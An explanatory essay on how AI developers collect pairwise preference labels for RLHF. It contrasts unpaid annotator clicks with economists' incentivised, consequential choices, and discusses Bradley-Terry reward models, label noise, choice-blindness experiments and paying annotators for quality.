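# Unpaid preference judgements and choices with real consequences in measuring what people want from AI

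## What counts as a real stake

Companies that build AI assistants mostly learn which answers people want by asking them. A person called an annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The record of this judgement is called a pairwise label, and developers train their systems on large collections of these labels. Annotators are usually paid by the hour, and which answer they mark makes no difference to their own day.

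Experimental economists have been measuring what people want for much longer than AI researchers have, and most of them distrust unpaid judgements. In their experiments, participants spend, earn or give away money, or take home the thing they chose. How far this distrust is warranted for AI is an empirical question. Defining a real stake also takes some care, because researchers use the word "incentive" for largely unrelated kinds of payment.

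### One person, two questions

Suppose Ruth tries two AI assistants. One gives warm replies and tends to agree with whatever she suggests. The other is blunter and makes fewer mistakes. A researcher shows her a reply from each and asks which is better. She clicks on one, collects her fee and hears no more about it.

The next day the researcher comes back with twenty questions about a tax form. Ruth has to choose one of the assistants to answer all of them for her, and she will get 50 cents for each correct answer. If the agreeable one would get twelve right and the blunt one seventeen, choosing the agreeable one costs her $2.50, a small but real loss.

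Ruth's click is a stated preference, which covers what people say they want and what they say they would choose. Her decision about the tax form gives the researcher a revealed preference, which is one inferred from people's choices. The phrase goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from coherent purchasing behaviour alone.

AI researchers use "revealed" more loosely than economists do, which causes confusion. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compares stated and revealed preferences in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first reported how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The paper calls the ratings "revealed" preferences. The term makes sense as a way to separate judgements of particular answers from general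 priorities, but economists would class the ratings as stated preferences too, because they are still something people say.

The tax-form decision is also a consequential choice, meaning that the researcher carries it out, or may carry it out, and Ruth bears the result. The definition includes choices that only may be carried out because researchers often ask for many choices and then randomly pick one to carry out. A study procedure built on consequential choices is called an incentivised protocol.

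A consequence does not guarantee an honest answer. Say the researcher wants to know Ruth's willingness to pay for the blunt assistant, the most money she would give up to get it. If the researcher simply charges her whatever figure she names, she does well to name a low one. A rule is incentive-compatible when a person does best by answering truthfully. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised assistants, participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. The researchers then picked a model at random and sold access at their own cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. In the practice examples, Alice bids $3 for a model that costs $4 and gets nothing, while Bob bids $8 for one that costs $3 and pays $3. The bid settles whether a sale happens and never what it costs, so shading it can only lose Bob a bargain. (The BDM procedure,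 an older relative, draws the price at random.)

*Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) calls stakes real when participants' choices lead to real-world payoffs or consequences. Hypothetical bias is the change in a result when researchers replace real stakes with imagined ones. For example, if 55 of 100 people asked to imagine the tax task say they would pick the agreeable assistant, and 40 of another 100 offered the actual task pick it, the bias is 15 percentage points.

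Both the stakes and the question changed between Ruth's click and her tax-form decision. She was first asked "which reply is better?" and later "which assistant do you want for this job?" A person could sincerely answer these differently, so the gap between her two choices doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the stakes. To isolate that effect, a researcher has to keep the question the same.

### From clicks to a reward model

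Ruth's click affects the assistant indirectly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the process. Developers first use the pooled comparisons of many crowdworkers to train a separate reward model that can score any piece of text. They then adjust the assistant, by trial and error, towards text that scores highly. The reward model stands in for the annotators, who could never read everything the assistant produces in training.

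The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that people choose each response 50% of the time. With a score difference of 1, they choose the higher-scored response about 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, about 88%. Adding a hundred to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

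Training applies the formula in reverse, starting with arbitrary scores from the reward model and adjusting them to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With A one point ahead, a click for A incurs a penalty of 0.31 (the negative logarithm of 0.73) and a click for B a penalty of 1.31, so repeated clicks for B narrow the gap. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

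The formula doesn't account for why somebody clicked. Lambert points out in the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the effects of the annotator's culture and the interface. The score also reflects the absence of stakes. If 73 of 100 annotators click on the agreeable reply, its score ends up about a point higher than the other reply's, and training pushes the assistant towards agreeableness. The same formula would push it towards bluntness if 73 of 100 people with money at stake picked the blunt assistant.

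### Three payments called incentives

The most common arrangement is flat pay for time. Ruth gets the same fee whichever reply she clicks on, so the fee encourages her to take part but gives her no reason to favour one reply over another. Economists would hardly count this as an incentive. In the handbook chapter *Incentives*, Cox and Sadiraj call a payment "salient" only if it varies with what the participant does, which a participation fee doesn't. Healy's course slides, *Vernon's Precepts*, use the show-up fee as the standard example of a payment that fails this test.

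A developer may instead pay a bonus for label quality, for example when an annotator's clicks agree with an expert's. This bonus rewards matching someone else's judgement, so it isn't a real stake in the annotator's own preference. It is easy to mistake for one because the money depends on the click and is salient by Cox and Sadiraj's definition. If Ruth suspects that the expert favours agreeable replies, she has a reason to click on the agreeable reply regardless of which reply she would want for herself.

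A real stake is a consequence that follows from the choice itself. For example, if Ruth picks the blunt assistant, it answers her tax questions, and she gets whatever it earns without anyone grading her choice.

Actual studies mix these payments, and "bonus" can refer to a reward for quality or to a real stake. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), researchers compared the risk attitudes of 547 people and 54 language models. They paid the people about $18 an hour regardless, and gave each a 10% chance of a bonus, averaging about $6.30, that came from carrying out one of the person's own choices between small lotteries. The researchers describe both of their experiments as incentivised. Yet each participant also filled in a survey and either rated or wrote responses, and the bonus did not depend on any of that. So a single session held consequential choices and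 costless answers side by side, under one label. (The researchers kept a set of larger lotteries away from the human participants because real payouts on that scale would have been impractical.)

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) comes closer to Ruth's situation. Participants got $5 for finishing, plus a bonus. They chose between lotteries and wrote a description of their preferences for an AI agent, which then chose lotteries for them. The researchers drew one of four sets of 13 lottery pairs to determine the bonus, so a careless description could lead the agent to choose badly with the participant's money.

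A question about a serious subject doesn't necessarily give the person answering it a real stake. Suppose Ruth compares two answers to a question about chest pain. She has no chest pain and nobody will act on her choice that afternoon, so she has no more at stake than if the question were about a poem. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which deals with pay in studies of how people decide with AI assistance, warns that participants usually come from platforms where money is the main draw, so pay can become their motivation instead of the importance of the decision. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that people often answer such questions without holding a real opinion, and that this is common on the value judgements that matter most.

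Asking for an answer in dollars doesn't create a real stake either. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, but nobody charged them. The researchers concede that an ideal procedure would sometimes collect the payment, but they say this is difficult to arrange with language models. They also say that paid and unpaid figures are "not majorly dissimilar", citing Murphy and colleagues (2005). Fitzgerald cites Murphy and colleagues (2005) for an average overstatement of 35%, which is arguably a major difference.

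### Why economists came to insist

The economists' rule began as a complaint about an experiment much like modern labelling. Moscati (2004) describes the experiment in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*. In 1930 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked a woman to compare a bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, with more than 200 other combinations in random order and say which she preferred. He fitted curves to her answers, assuming that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The curves fitted rather well, but the hats and shoes were hypothetical.

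When Thurstone presented the work in 1932, the economist Mordecai Ezekiel objected that people's answers to questionnaires differ from what they do. In 1942 the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman made the objection more influentially, arguing that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli". They sketched an alternative in which a child chooses between combinations of candy and ice cream and has to eat the one chosen. But they doubted that it would work, because the researcher would have to repeat the offers day after day, and the child's tastes would change in the meantime.

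In 1951, Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried to give students a real stake in their choices by having them rank plates of scrambled eggs and bacon, on the condition that each student eat everything they chose. Their account of the eating is so vague that Moscati concludes the students probably never ate the food.

Experimenters found real stakes easier to arrange with money than with meals. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran gambles for small real sums in 1948 and 1949, after discussions with Friedman and Wallis among others, and Fitzgerald reports that by the end of the 1950s most experimental economists used real stakes. They worried that imagined stakes would shift the average answer, and that people would answer carelessly, making the data noisier.

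Vernon Smith developed a theory behind the practice of paying participants in experiments, beginning with *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). Its central device is induced value. For example, the researcher promises a buyer $3.50 for a token, and a buyer who gets one in the experimental market for $3.00 keeps the 50 cents. Provided that people prefer more money to less, the researcher knows what the token is worth to the buyer without having to ask. Smith argued in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) that in a credible experiment, "real people must make real decisions" about things of real value. He accepted that participants can take make-believe profits seriously, but said the results then tend to vary more with who runs the experiment and who takes part. He also warned that the reward has to be large relative to the effort of thinking.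 With $2.50 at stake, a participant may not bother to check which of two AI assistants is more accurate.

Ruth's tax task also has induced value, because the researcher, not Ruth, decided that a correct answer is worth 50 cents. Since the stake is money, her choice shows which assistant she expects to earn more with. She may still prefer the other one for conversation.

Psychologists never adopted the rule of paying participants by performance. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, found that economists almost always did so, while psychologists usually paid a flat fee or gave course credit. An annotator on an hourly wage is in the same position as the psychologists' participants, because the wage doesn't depend on which answers the annotator gives.

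### Why AI developers did without

AI developers adopted comparisons with no real stake to solve a practical problem, not because they had weighed up this debate. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. Christiano and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can still recognise a good attempt, so the team had contractors watch pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better clip. The average pair took them three to five seconds. The team used comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. With 900 comparisons, in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

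The labelling was also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. Paying out $8.50 on each of 5,000 choices like Ruth's would cost $42,500.

The missing stake hardly mattered for backflips. The researchers made those comparisons themselves to convey a goal to a machine, and whether a robot has landed on its foot doesn't depend on what the person judging it wants. According to Lambert and colleagues, researchers then applied the method to language. In 2019 they had people choose among four continuations of a text, then switched to pairs for judging summaries, and by 2022 were training general chat assistants this way. The procedure stayed much the same, but what people were asked to judge changed. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use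 what they remember about a user, participants saw two responses side by side and selected the one they "would prefer to receive". That question is about what people want for themselves, but it is hypothetical, so Wallis and Friedman's objection applies to it as it did to the hats.

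## Collecting pairwise labels and finding out what they record

Before annotators compare any responses, a research team picks the prompts, has a model write two responses to each, words the question, and decides how to handle ties and careless annotators. The team then fits a reward model to the remaining labels. Any of these decisions can change which responses the reward model scores higher.

### From prompts to a reward model

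Many teams take their prompts from a stock collection, but participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* each supplied 100 recent questions from their own ChatGPT history. A language model wrote two replies to each question, one with access to the memories the participant had stored about themselves and one without. Another model then kept the 15 pairs per participant in which the memories made the most difference. This screening is sensible because people can't say much about two nearly identical replies, but it means that the labels cover unusual questions rather than typical ones.

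Participants picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers excluded 151 of the 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. Of the remaining 821, 148 were ties, which the basic Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for. The team built and tested its reward model on only the 291 pairs in which a participant had rated one reply much better.

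The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out labels for which the model gives the higher score to the reply the person chose. This model's accuracy was 72.8%.

Even the number of replies shown at a time matters. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) exam
ined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model on human labels, with four replies to each question instead of the usual two. One was a short reply from GPT-3.5 and three were fuller replies from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of annotators favoured the fuller kind, the reward model learned to score the short kind higher.

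The cause is vote-splitting. Suppose 100 annotators each choose from four replies, one short and three fuller ones that are practically the same. If 70 of them like fuller replies and split evenly among the three, each fuller reply gets about 23 clicks, while the short one gets 30. The version of the Bradley-Terry formula for longer lists then gives the short reply a lead of about 0.25 points. If the same people had compared the short reply with only one fuller reply, the fuller one would have won 70 to 30.

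### Do people agree with each other, or with themselves?

Teams usually check their labels by having several people judge the same pairs. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators judged 120 pairs. The researchers dropped one of them for agreeing with the others less than the others agreed among themselves. The remaining five scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were about ties: in 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one saw a tie and the other a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. (Dropping the odd one out is bound to raise the agreement, and that person may simply have wanted something different from an answer.)

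Averages over many labels are much steadier than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside AI responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half separately. The two estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1.

But averaging preserves biases that annotators share, just as it preserves their shared preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. It recommends controlling for length, checking facts, bringing in experts, and auditing periodically in case annotators' standards drift.

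A harder test is to ask the same person twice. Ten participants in the memory study came back after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally rated it "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better".

If we leave aside people who switched to a tie, this result fits participants who have real preferences but apply them inconsistently. Somebody who picks her favourite 80% of the time will match her earlier choice only 68% of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. When a preference is slight, though, a single click is close to random.

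Ghafouri and colleagues found serious inconsistencies in two public datasets of ratings. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, in which a user typed "Hello" and the AI offered to help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harmfulness rating of 100, and a reworded version of it a rating of 0. Ratings for pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

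The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no opinion to report. That percentage applies only to the contradictions they examined, not to all ratings. Of the 683 pairs of near-duplicates in that dataset, 547 showed no contradiction of that size.

Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. However, the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may arise partly because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

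These were also ratings on a 100-point scale, which is harder than saying which of two replies is better. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they worry that annotators may form opinions on the spot when questions are value-laden.

### Changing the question

People would probably sometimes choose different replies if asked "which reply is more helpful?" rather than "which reply would you rather get?" However, the direct evidence on wording is limited and comes from a simple computer game.

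Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people two short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move cost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. Everyone learned these rules first, so that the groups had the same goal and differed only in the question they got:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
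- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The last two questions can have different answers, because a vehicle can pick up coins while driving away from its destination. Asking about immediate outcomes shifted the labels towards the path that earned more points in the stretch shown. Asking about decision-making shifted them towards better driving, but chance could explain that shift. Both effects were small, and each group had only nine people.

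The team tried again with a map on which tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. This time neither reworded question moved the labels significantly towards the standard it was meant to promote. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned, but it moved their labels significantly towards reflecting the quality of the decisions.

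Training had a stronger effect than wording. When the researchers taught people a rule for comparing paths and had them practise it, their labels moved clearly towards that rule. Each group had ten people. Rewording the question can also change labels, but a researcher can't be sure in which direction.

People can also read the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each of them twice wouldn't expose the problem, because each would apply their own meaning again and give the same answer as before.

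### Fifty people and 200 swapped choices

If annotators know what they want, they should notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a trick psychologists first used with photographs of faces. In the original experiments, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, received the other by sleight of hand, and often explained why they had chosen it. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

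Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of labelled conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. Participants read the context and clicked on the better of two responses shown side by side. On ten of the trials, a new page then asked them to write a reason for their choice. On six of these, the page showed only the response they had selected. On the other four, it showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as the one they had selected.

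Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. They did not notice or did not mention the other 91%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the rejected reply, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

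The written reasons don't support the conclusion that 91% of labels are worthless. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the reason matched the response the person had chosen and not the one on the screen, so these people evidently remembered something about their choice and had a reason for it. In 71 cases, the reason was too vague to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it". The person clearly defended the substituted response in only 42 cases (21%). Nine participants who had never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of the silence was probably politeness or a wish to get on with a paid job.

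The layout also made the swap hard to catch. Participants couldn't see the two responses together again, and the page didn't say whether they were looking at A or B. Ordinary labelling has no such page, and the software simply stores the annotator's click. In Wu's experiment, participants had already made their original click before the deception began. The experiment therefore tests how firmly people hold on to a choice once they have made it, which is related to whether the click was right but isn't the same thing.

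In the same experiment, Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between their own researchers and the annotators.

Wu had no condition with real stakes, so it is an open question whether people judging AI text would be more attentive if they had to live with their choice. Experiments with food give little reason to expect this. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared jams by taste and teas by smell. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider inside, so an experimenter could turn them over and serve the rejected product as the chosen one. Half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they picked.

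Shoppers noticed about a third of the swaps. The promise of a gift made no difference for jam. For tea, the detection rate was lower with the gift (19.6%) than without it (46.3%). The researchers suspect that some shoppers with nothing at stake claimed to have noticed when they hadn't.

Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, repeated the trick with children and chocolate. Only 10-20% of the children missed the swap, and again, really receiving the chocolate they had chosen made no difference to how often they noticed. Children who said they liked chocolate more noticed the swap more often. This suggests that caring about the product helps people notice a swap more than receiving it does, though a jar of jam or a piece of chocolate is a small stake.

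Wu also cites studies in which choice blindness changed people's later preferences. If choices in general had this effect, giving each label would slightly change the annotator's preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* tested the simpler idea that merely choosing something makes people like it more, and found no such effect in a large online experiment with real lottery payoffs. Participants chose between well-defined sums of money and were not deceived, so the result doesn't rule out a change in preferences after a swap.

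### Flipping labels on purpose

Some labels are certainly wrong, or at least would change if the same pairs were labelled again. To see how much this matters, Wu reversed a random share of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. The two models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small compared with reward models in commercial use.

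Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average gap in score between the chosen and the rejected response on untouched test pairs. Halving this gap required reversing 16.3% of the labels in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one. Pairwise accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

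The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If 90 of 100 people would click on A in a pair, the formula puts A about 2.2 points ahead. Reversing 16% of the clicks at random leaves A with about 77 of them and a lead of 1.2. The gap has nearly halved, but accuracy depends only on which option is ahead, and with random reversals that is still A until half the labels are wrong. A model should learn smaller gaps from noisier labels, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself indicate a worse ranking.

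Wu has better evidence of harm than the shrinking gap. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller reward model picked a different response in 11% of the test pairs, and with 30% reversed, in 20%. Many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Retraining on clean labels would presumably have changed some picks too. The models trained with reversed labels also gave more weight to length when scoring responses.

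Wu then had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let the reward models pick the best, and scored the picks with an undamaged reward model. The picks got worse as the damage increased. With half the labels reversed, they were necessarily no better than random picks, because reversing half the labels at random removes all their information. Yet every damaged model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 numbers tends to be greater than the highest of four even when all of them are noise, so the rising scores would have looked like steady progress to a developer.

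Wu also found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. This matters because human inconsistency is concentrated in close pairs, as the repeat judgements in the memory study suggest. But the test is harsher than indecision, because Wu reversed every one of those pairs, while an annotator who can't decide between two replies would get only about half of them the wrong way round.

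All these percentages are in addition to the errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10-15%, an estimate that looks low. If two people are equally likely to pick the better response and make their mistakes independently, 63% agreement means that each is wrong about 24% of the time. At the 56.1% agreement in Wu's own experiment, each is wrong about a third of the time. This calculation assumes that each pair has a better response, but some of the disagreement must come from people who want different things.

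### One medical correction against two nicer phrasings

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that developers could still train the wrong assistant even if every annotator gave careful labels that never changed. Pairwise labels are ordinal data, which record which option is better but not by how much. Cardinal data record both.

Two assistants, A and B, might give different answers to three questions. On a medical question, A corrects a dangerous error that B makes. On the other two, B's answers are right and slightly more elegantly phrased than A's. The labels show two wins for B and one for A. Most people would rather have A, but the labels don't record that the medical question matters more.

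The proof needs only two questions. Suppose assistant A gives the better answer to the first and assistant B gives the better answer to the second. Two developers, Dana and Femi, agree on this, so they produce identical labels. But Dana cares more about the first question and wants A, while Femi cares more about the second and wants B. A training method that uses only the labels has to pick the same assistant for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong one. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because Dana's and Femi's would still be identical.

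The theorem implies that no method can guarantee the right result from such labels alone, not that training on them usually fails. The researchers give a good reason to doubt that the Bradley-Terry model recovers the size of a preference from how many people choose each response. The share of clicks shows how easily people can tell which response is better, which can be quite different from how much they care. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs produce close to 100% agreement, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain just one label per pair, which isn't enough to calculate a share.

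Real stakes wouldn't solve the problem either. If Ruth had to live with each reply she clicked on, she would have a reason to click carefully, but her click would still record only which reply she wanted. Her choice between two assistants for her tax form is also ordinal, but she is comparing whole assistants on the job she needs done, so she does the weighing herself. Such choices are hard to collect at scale. The researchers point out that someone might need weeks to decide which of two general-purpose models they prefer.

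### Putting a price on the better answer

Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay for the better response. The reward model learns to make the difference between the two responses' scores match this amount, instead of only scoring the preferred response higher. If labellers would pay $100 for the medical correction and 20 cents for each improvement in style, response A scores much higher.

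Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, produced more than 25,000 such judgements, which the researchers released as CardinalPrefs. The labellers said that naming a price made each item take roughly 6-10% longer. The values look sensible at the extremes. One labeller valued a proper answer about data structures 6.34 above a reply that was only a spreadsheet error message, while a slightly better explanation of "nuclear family" got 0.13.

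To find out whether prices help, the researchers built pairs of models that differed on three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model they preferred overall. The researchers then checked which model each training method would favour. Training on prices favoured the labeller's choice in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain labels.

The two methods disagreed in only 48 of the 401 cases. Prices were right in 44 of these and plain labels in 16. (These add up to more than 48 because either answer counted as right when the labeller had no preference.) The advantage of 28 cases is statistically significant, but the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate a result. The final verdict on the two models was also as hypothetical as the prices, so the experiment shows only that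 what people say they would pay fits what they say they prefer.

Full-scale training gave mixed results. In a simulation, where a reward model supplied noiseless scores in place of human prices, training on the size of each difference produced 50% more reward than training on its direction. This shows how useful the true sizes would be if somebody could measure them. With the actual human data the gains were much smaller:

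| Measure | Trained on plain labels | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, counting high-priced pairs more | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a knowledge test | 56.7% | 56.4% |

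As intended, training on prices made the model slightly more accurate on substance and less accurate on style. But both models ranked responses barely better than chance, and the researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons. The results also depended heavily on how far training allowed the model to move from its starting point. On the first measure, the model trained on prices led by 65% to 50% with one setting, but both models scored 34% with another.

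### What an imaginary dollar is worth

Nobody paid any of these prices, and the review that the researchers cite in their defence found a median overstatement of 35%.

A better defence than the one they give is that overstating every price by the same 35% would not affect training, because multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The ranking can change only if people exaggerate some things more than others. Suppose a labeller would really pay $5 for a medical correction and $3 for each of two improvements in style. The two style improvements together are worth more to her, $6 against $5. If imagining a medical emergency makes her say $10 for the correction while her other figures stay the same, the correction wins, and training produces an assistant that she wants less. The researchers would therefore need to know whether the overstatement varies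 with the kind of answer, rather than its typical size, but they collected no paid bids to check this.

Comparing labellers is also difficult because the theory assumes that a dollar always adds the same amount of satisfaction. This is reasonable for one person and a few dollars, but five dollars may mean a lot to a student and very little to a well-paid freelancer. The researchers therefore divided each labeller's bids by the spread of those bids, which made the typical bid about the same size for everyone.

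They justify this with a theorem that rescaling doesn't matter, but the theorem only covers a single scale applied to all the prompts. In the training data each item came from a single labeller, so five separate scales enlarge the prices on some prompts and shrink them on others. If one labeller got mostly medical questions and another mostly spelling corrections, the adjustment would make a typical medical correction count as much as a typical spelling correction, which is the mistake that prices were meant to prevent. With thousands of items each, assigned at random, the labellers' mixes of prompts should be similar enough to avoid this. Even then, the adjustment would erase any real difference in how much labellers care about good answers.

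Only some of the figures were in dollars. For the rest, labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the researchers pooled the two kinds to get a larger sample. On a small set of items that more than one person judged, labellers agreed about 67% of the time, roughly the same as for ordinary labels.

Charging the labellers would not have been a simple fix, because they were pricing answers to other people's questions. A freelancer who already knows what a data structure is, or doesn't want to know, would pay nothing for a better explanation of one. With real money at stake, most of the bids might have dropped to zero, and they would have been accurate. To get informative bids, a researcher has to find people who need the answers.

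## Paying annotators for quality, and labels that steer the model

Finding people who need the answers takes time, so companies usually address careless labels more simply, by checking some of an annotator's work and paying a bonus if it looks good. The bonus still gives Ruth no stake in her own preference, but it can make her read more carefully.

### How much effort a bonus buys

Economists describe this situation with a principal-agent model, in which a principal (the company) pays an agent (the annotator) for work it can't fully observe. The company first announces how many items it will check, *n*, and how pay will depend on the result. These terms must be ones the annotator would accept. The annotator then chooses whatever level of effort suits them best under those terms.

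Suppose Ruth gets $1 for a batch of comparisons and another 50 cents if she answers two hidden test questions correctly. She will pass if she reads everything carefully, but she would also pass a quarter of the time by clicking at random, so careful reading earns her an extra 37.5 cents on average. If avoiding the effort of reading is worth more to her than that, she does better to click at random.

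With ten test questions, someone who clicked at random would almost never earn the bonus. But someone who read 95% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would miss at least one question, and lose the bonus, about 22% of the time. The company can allow a mistake or two, but then Ruth can also put in a little less effort.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate what this costs the company. In their model, the annotator either reads a pair or flips a coin, and quality is the share of pairs read. They compare a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure the company's shortfall under each scheme relative to a company that can see effort directly. As the number of checks *n* grows, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with the pass mark and like $1/n$ with proportional pay. By these formulas,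 going from 25 checks to 100 reduces the shortfall to about 42% of its original size with the pass mark and to 25% with proportional pay.

The pass mark does worse because more precise checking lets the annotator aim just above it. The shortfall itself arises because people dislike uncertain pay and the company has to compensate them for the uncertainty. The shortfall would disappear if annotators cared only about their average earnings.

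### Checking a label that has no right answer

The company also has to decide what to check the labels against. Experts are the obvious choice, but they have tastes too. Suppose careful people, including the expert, would pick the first reply in each pair 70% of the time. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who flips a coin on every fifth pair agrees on 56.4%. Telling the two annotators apart would take thousands of checks.

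Real datasets contain some clearer pairs, but Liu and colleagues still estimate that on three of the four they examined, a company would need to check 100 to 500 items per annotator. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the checker knows how the population would split on every pair. An annotator might label 1,000 pairs a week, and a company that could pay for that much expert checking could have the experts do the labelling instead.

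The researchers propose showing annotators some pairs twice and paying them for giving the same answer both times. Ruth can then choose the blunt reply without losing money, as long as she chooses it both times. Of the usual quality checks, this one interferes least with the annotator's own preference.

But it depends on careful people being consistent. In the researchers' main calculation of what the company gains, a careful annotator contradicts herself on only 1% of repeats, whereas participants in the memory study made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. If careful annotators were that inconsistent, the annotator who flips a coin on every fifth pair would repeat herself about 64% of the time. That gap of about four points is wider than the one from the expert check in the example above, but still narrow. The model also assumes that careless people click at random, but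 someone who always clicked on the longer reply would be perfectly consistent without reading either reply.

### Golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, relies on test items whose answers the company already knows. These golden questions need nearly certain answers, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, half of them would fail and someone flipping a coin would do just as well. The questions also have to look like ordinary items, or annotators could concentrate on them and click through the rest.

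The researchers find suitable pairs by keeping those an existing reward model is most confident about. Among the most confident 10% of pairs, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, since annotators can defeat a small set more easily.

To test the idea, they recruited 90 people online, gave each of them nine pairs of responses, and asked them to select the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

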